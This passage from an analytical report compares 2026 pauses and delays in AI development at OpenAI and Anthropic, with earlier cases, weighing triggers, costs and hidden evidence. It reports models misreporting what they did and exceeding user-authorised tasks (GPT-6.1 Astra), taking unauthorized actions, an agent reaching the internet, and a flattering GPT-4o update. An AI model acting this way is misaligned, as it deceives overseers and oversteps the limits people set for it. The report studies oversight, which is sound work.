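On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had been less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and had gone beyond the tasks users authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI did not say that the model had harmed anyone.

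Only the model's release stopped. OpenAI said that the model was not part of the training pause and that it hoped to train the same base model further, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on the blog thezvi.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as a normal business decision, and that is at least partly plausible. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a risky one, and companies often drop products that test badly. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a dangerous model that customers would love.

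### Anthropic's two halts

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were taking measures such as slowing some releases, but named only OpenAI as having paused work. By 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) had reported that Anthropic also paused parts of its work after its own security incidents and had already resumed most of it under new safeguards.

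On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and was not a response to a specific incident or concern, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

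Scripps News reports that Anthropic is using the training delay to move technical staff to safety and security projects and to set up computers that better protect model weights. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. The training delay will continue past January if Amodei is not satisfied with the progress.

This delay most closely resembles OpenAI's safety cases, under which work waits until someone has shown that it is safe enough to begin. Neither a harm trigger nor a risk trigger describes the delay, because there was no particular signal and so no evidence to weigh.

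### Harm first, then caution

Three of the halts clearly followed harm: the suspension of Cruise, OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's partial pause. The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update probably belongs with them, although nobody had confirmed an injury. Brazil's order, the slowing of Astra, the September pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra were all responses to a risk.

Most of the risk-based halts came within three months of the Hugging Face break-in, which may have prompted them. Similarly, Canada began closing fishing grounds after a single right whale sighting only once 12 right whales had been found dead. In June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue when they had an alert but no victim. In September, the company stopped its most advanced training over an incident that seems to have hurt nobody. Supporters of risk triggers would say this change should not have required a break-in,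 but others could fairly reply that before July nobody knew which alerts mattered.

No regulator ordered any of the halts in 2026. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to stop the development of ChatGPT until outsiders had approved its safeguards. The motion, which thezvi quotes, relies heavily on OpenAI's statements, including its warnings that AI could threaten human survival. If companies expect their warnings to be cited in court filings, they have a reason to publish fewer of them. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on rules for the whole industry.

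### What the halts cost

The developers have described their costs mostly in general terms. OpenAI referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Amodei to "costly delays". The closest thing to a dollar figure comes from outside experts, who told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate does not include the cost of the pause itself. The 20% overhead for OpenAI's extra monitoring also continues after the halts end.

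Without a figure for the pause's cost, nobody can calculate its break-even probability, but an example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a two-week pause cost $50 million and might prevent an incident that would do $1 billion of damage. The pause would be worthwhile if it had more than a 5% chance of preventing the incident. After the events of July, a chance that high does not seem unreasonable.

Frequent pauses are a bigger worry. OpenAI's two-week pause and the 11-day pause in September add up to 25 days in about three months, which is more than a quarter of the time for the training runs that both affected. A company could easily tolerate this once, but might start raising its thresholds for pausing if it happened every three months.

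The same delay also gives up more progress when models are improving faster. The research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. Anthropic had already held back another model, Mythos, from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

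Investors did not seem alarmed by the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, although index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its indexes. Anthropic had released two models three weeks earlier, so it still had new products to sell.

A company that halts may lose less ground than it fears, because its competitors may halt too. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi concluded that Anthropic now had enough of a lead to hold back its best models for a while. Two months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, though it may have had other reasons.

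So far, low thresholds for halting have been affordable for rich companies that paused for a few weeks and kept selling their existing products. Cruise's halt cost the most, and it followed an injury. A smaller developer with one product could find it very hard to survive even a month's halt.

### What outsiders cannot see

Ten cases are too few to support a general rule, and eight of them come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Six of those eight happened between July and November 2026.

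Most of the evidence also comes from the companies that made the decisions. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for training its next model or will see the day it starts. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, provides a partial check. In it, the company had already told investors that it was delaying this training for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the delay is probably real. But Anthropic had evidently decided on it at least five weeks before Amodei presented it to the public.

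Both companies had reasons to publicise their caution. Fortune (2026) observed in September that they were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and that each seemed to be trying to look more safety-conscious than the other. Companies can be slower to disclose embarrassing news. Google disclosed its models' break-ins four months after they happened, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

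The record is least complete for signals that led to no halt. The public knows about the June alert at OpenAI and the uneasy GPT-4o testers because something went wrong afterwards. Staff may have dismissed hundreds of other alerts, rightly or wrongly, without anyone outside hearing of them. It is also impossible to observe what the paused runs would have done. We therefore cannot tell from these cases how often AI developers miss a real danger or stop for a false alarm.

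### The cases side by side

| Case and who decided | Signal and strength of evidence | Harm by then? | What stopped | How long | What ended it | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 (California DMV) | Crash on video; conclusive | Yes, one serious injury | Driverless cars in California | No fixed term | Still in force when General Motors ended funding | Part of a loss of over $10 billion |
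| Meta, 2024 (Brazil's ANPD) | New privacy policy; strong on Meta's practices, weak on harm | Not shown | AI training on Brazilians' data | 59 days | Meta accepted conditions | Some AI tools withdrawn |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 (OpenAI) | Testers' unease, then users' complaints; strong on flattery | Likely, unconfirmed | The update | Permanent | Previous version restored | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 (Anthropic) | Test results; danger not ruled out | No | Nothing | No halt | Release with stricter safeguards | About 24% more computing for prototype filters |
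| Training pause, summer 2026 (OpenAI) | Break-in at Hugging Face; conclusive | Yes | Reinforcement learning on the latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | New security standards; largest run back on 28 August | "Great cost"; $4–15 million to investigate |
| Astra, August 2026 (OpenAI) | Test results; preliminary, later firm | No | Work below new security standards, and release | 27 days from announcement to release | Stronger safeguards | Release some weeks late |
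| Training pause, September 2026 (OpenAI) | Agent reached the internet; conclusive | None reported | Training, evaluation and tool use of top models | 11 days | Fix, more testing and no internet access | One model abandoned |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 (OpenAI) | Test results; fairly strong | None reported | Release | Permanent | Base model kept for further training | One release lost |
| Partial pause, summer 2026 (Anthropic) | Its own security incidents; strong | Yes | Parts of its AI work | Mostly over by 1 September | New safeguards | None reported |
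| Training delay, November 2026 (Anthropic) | No specific signal | No | Initial training of the next model | At least six weeks | Due to end in January if Anthropic is satisfied | "Costly delays" |
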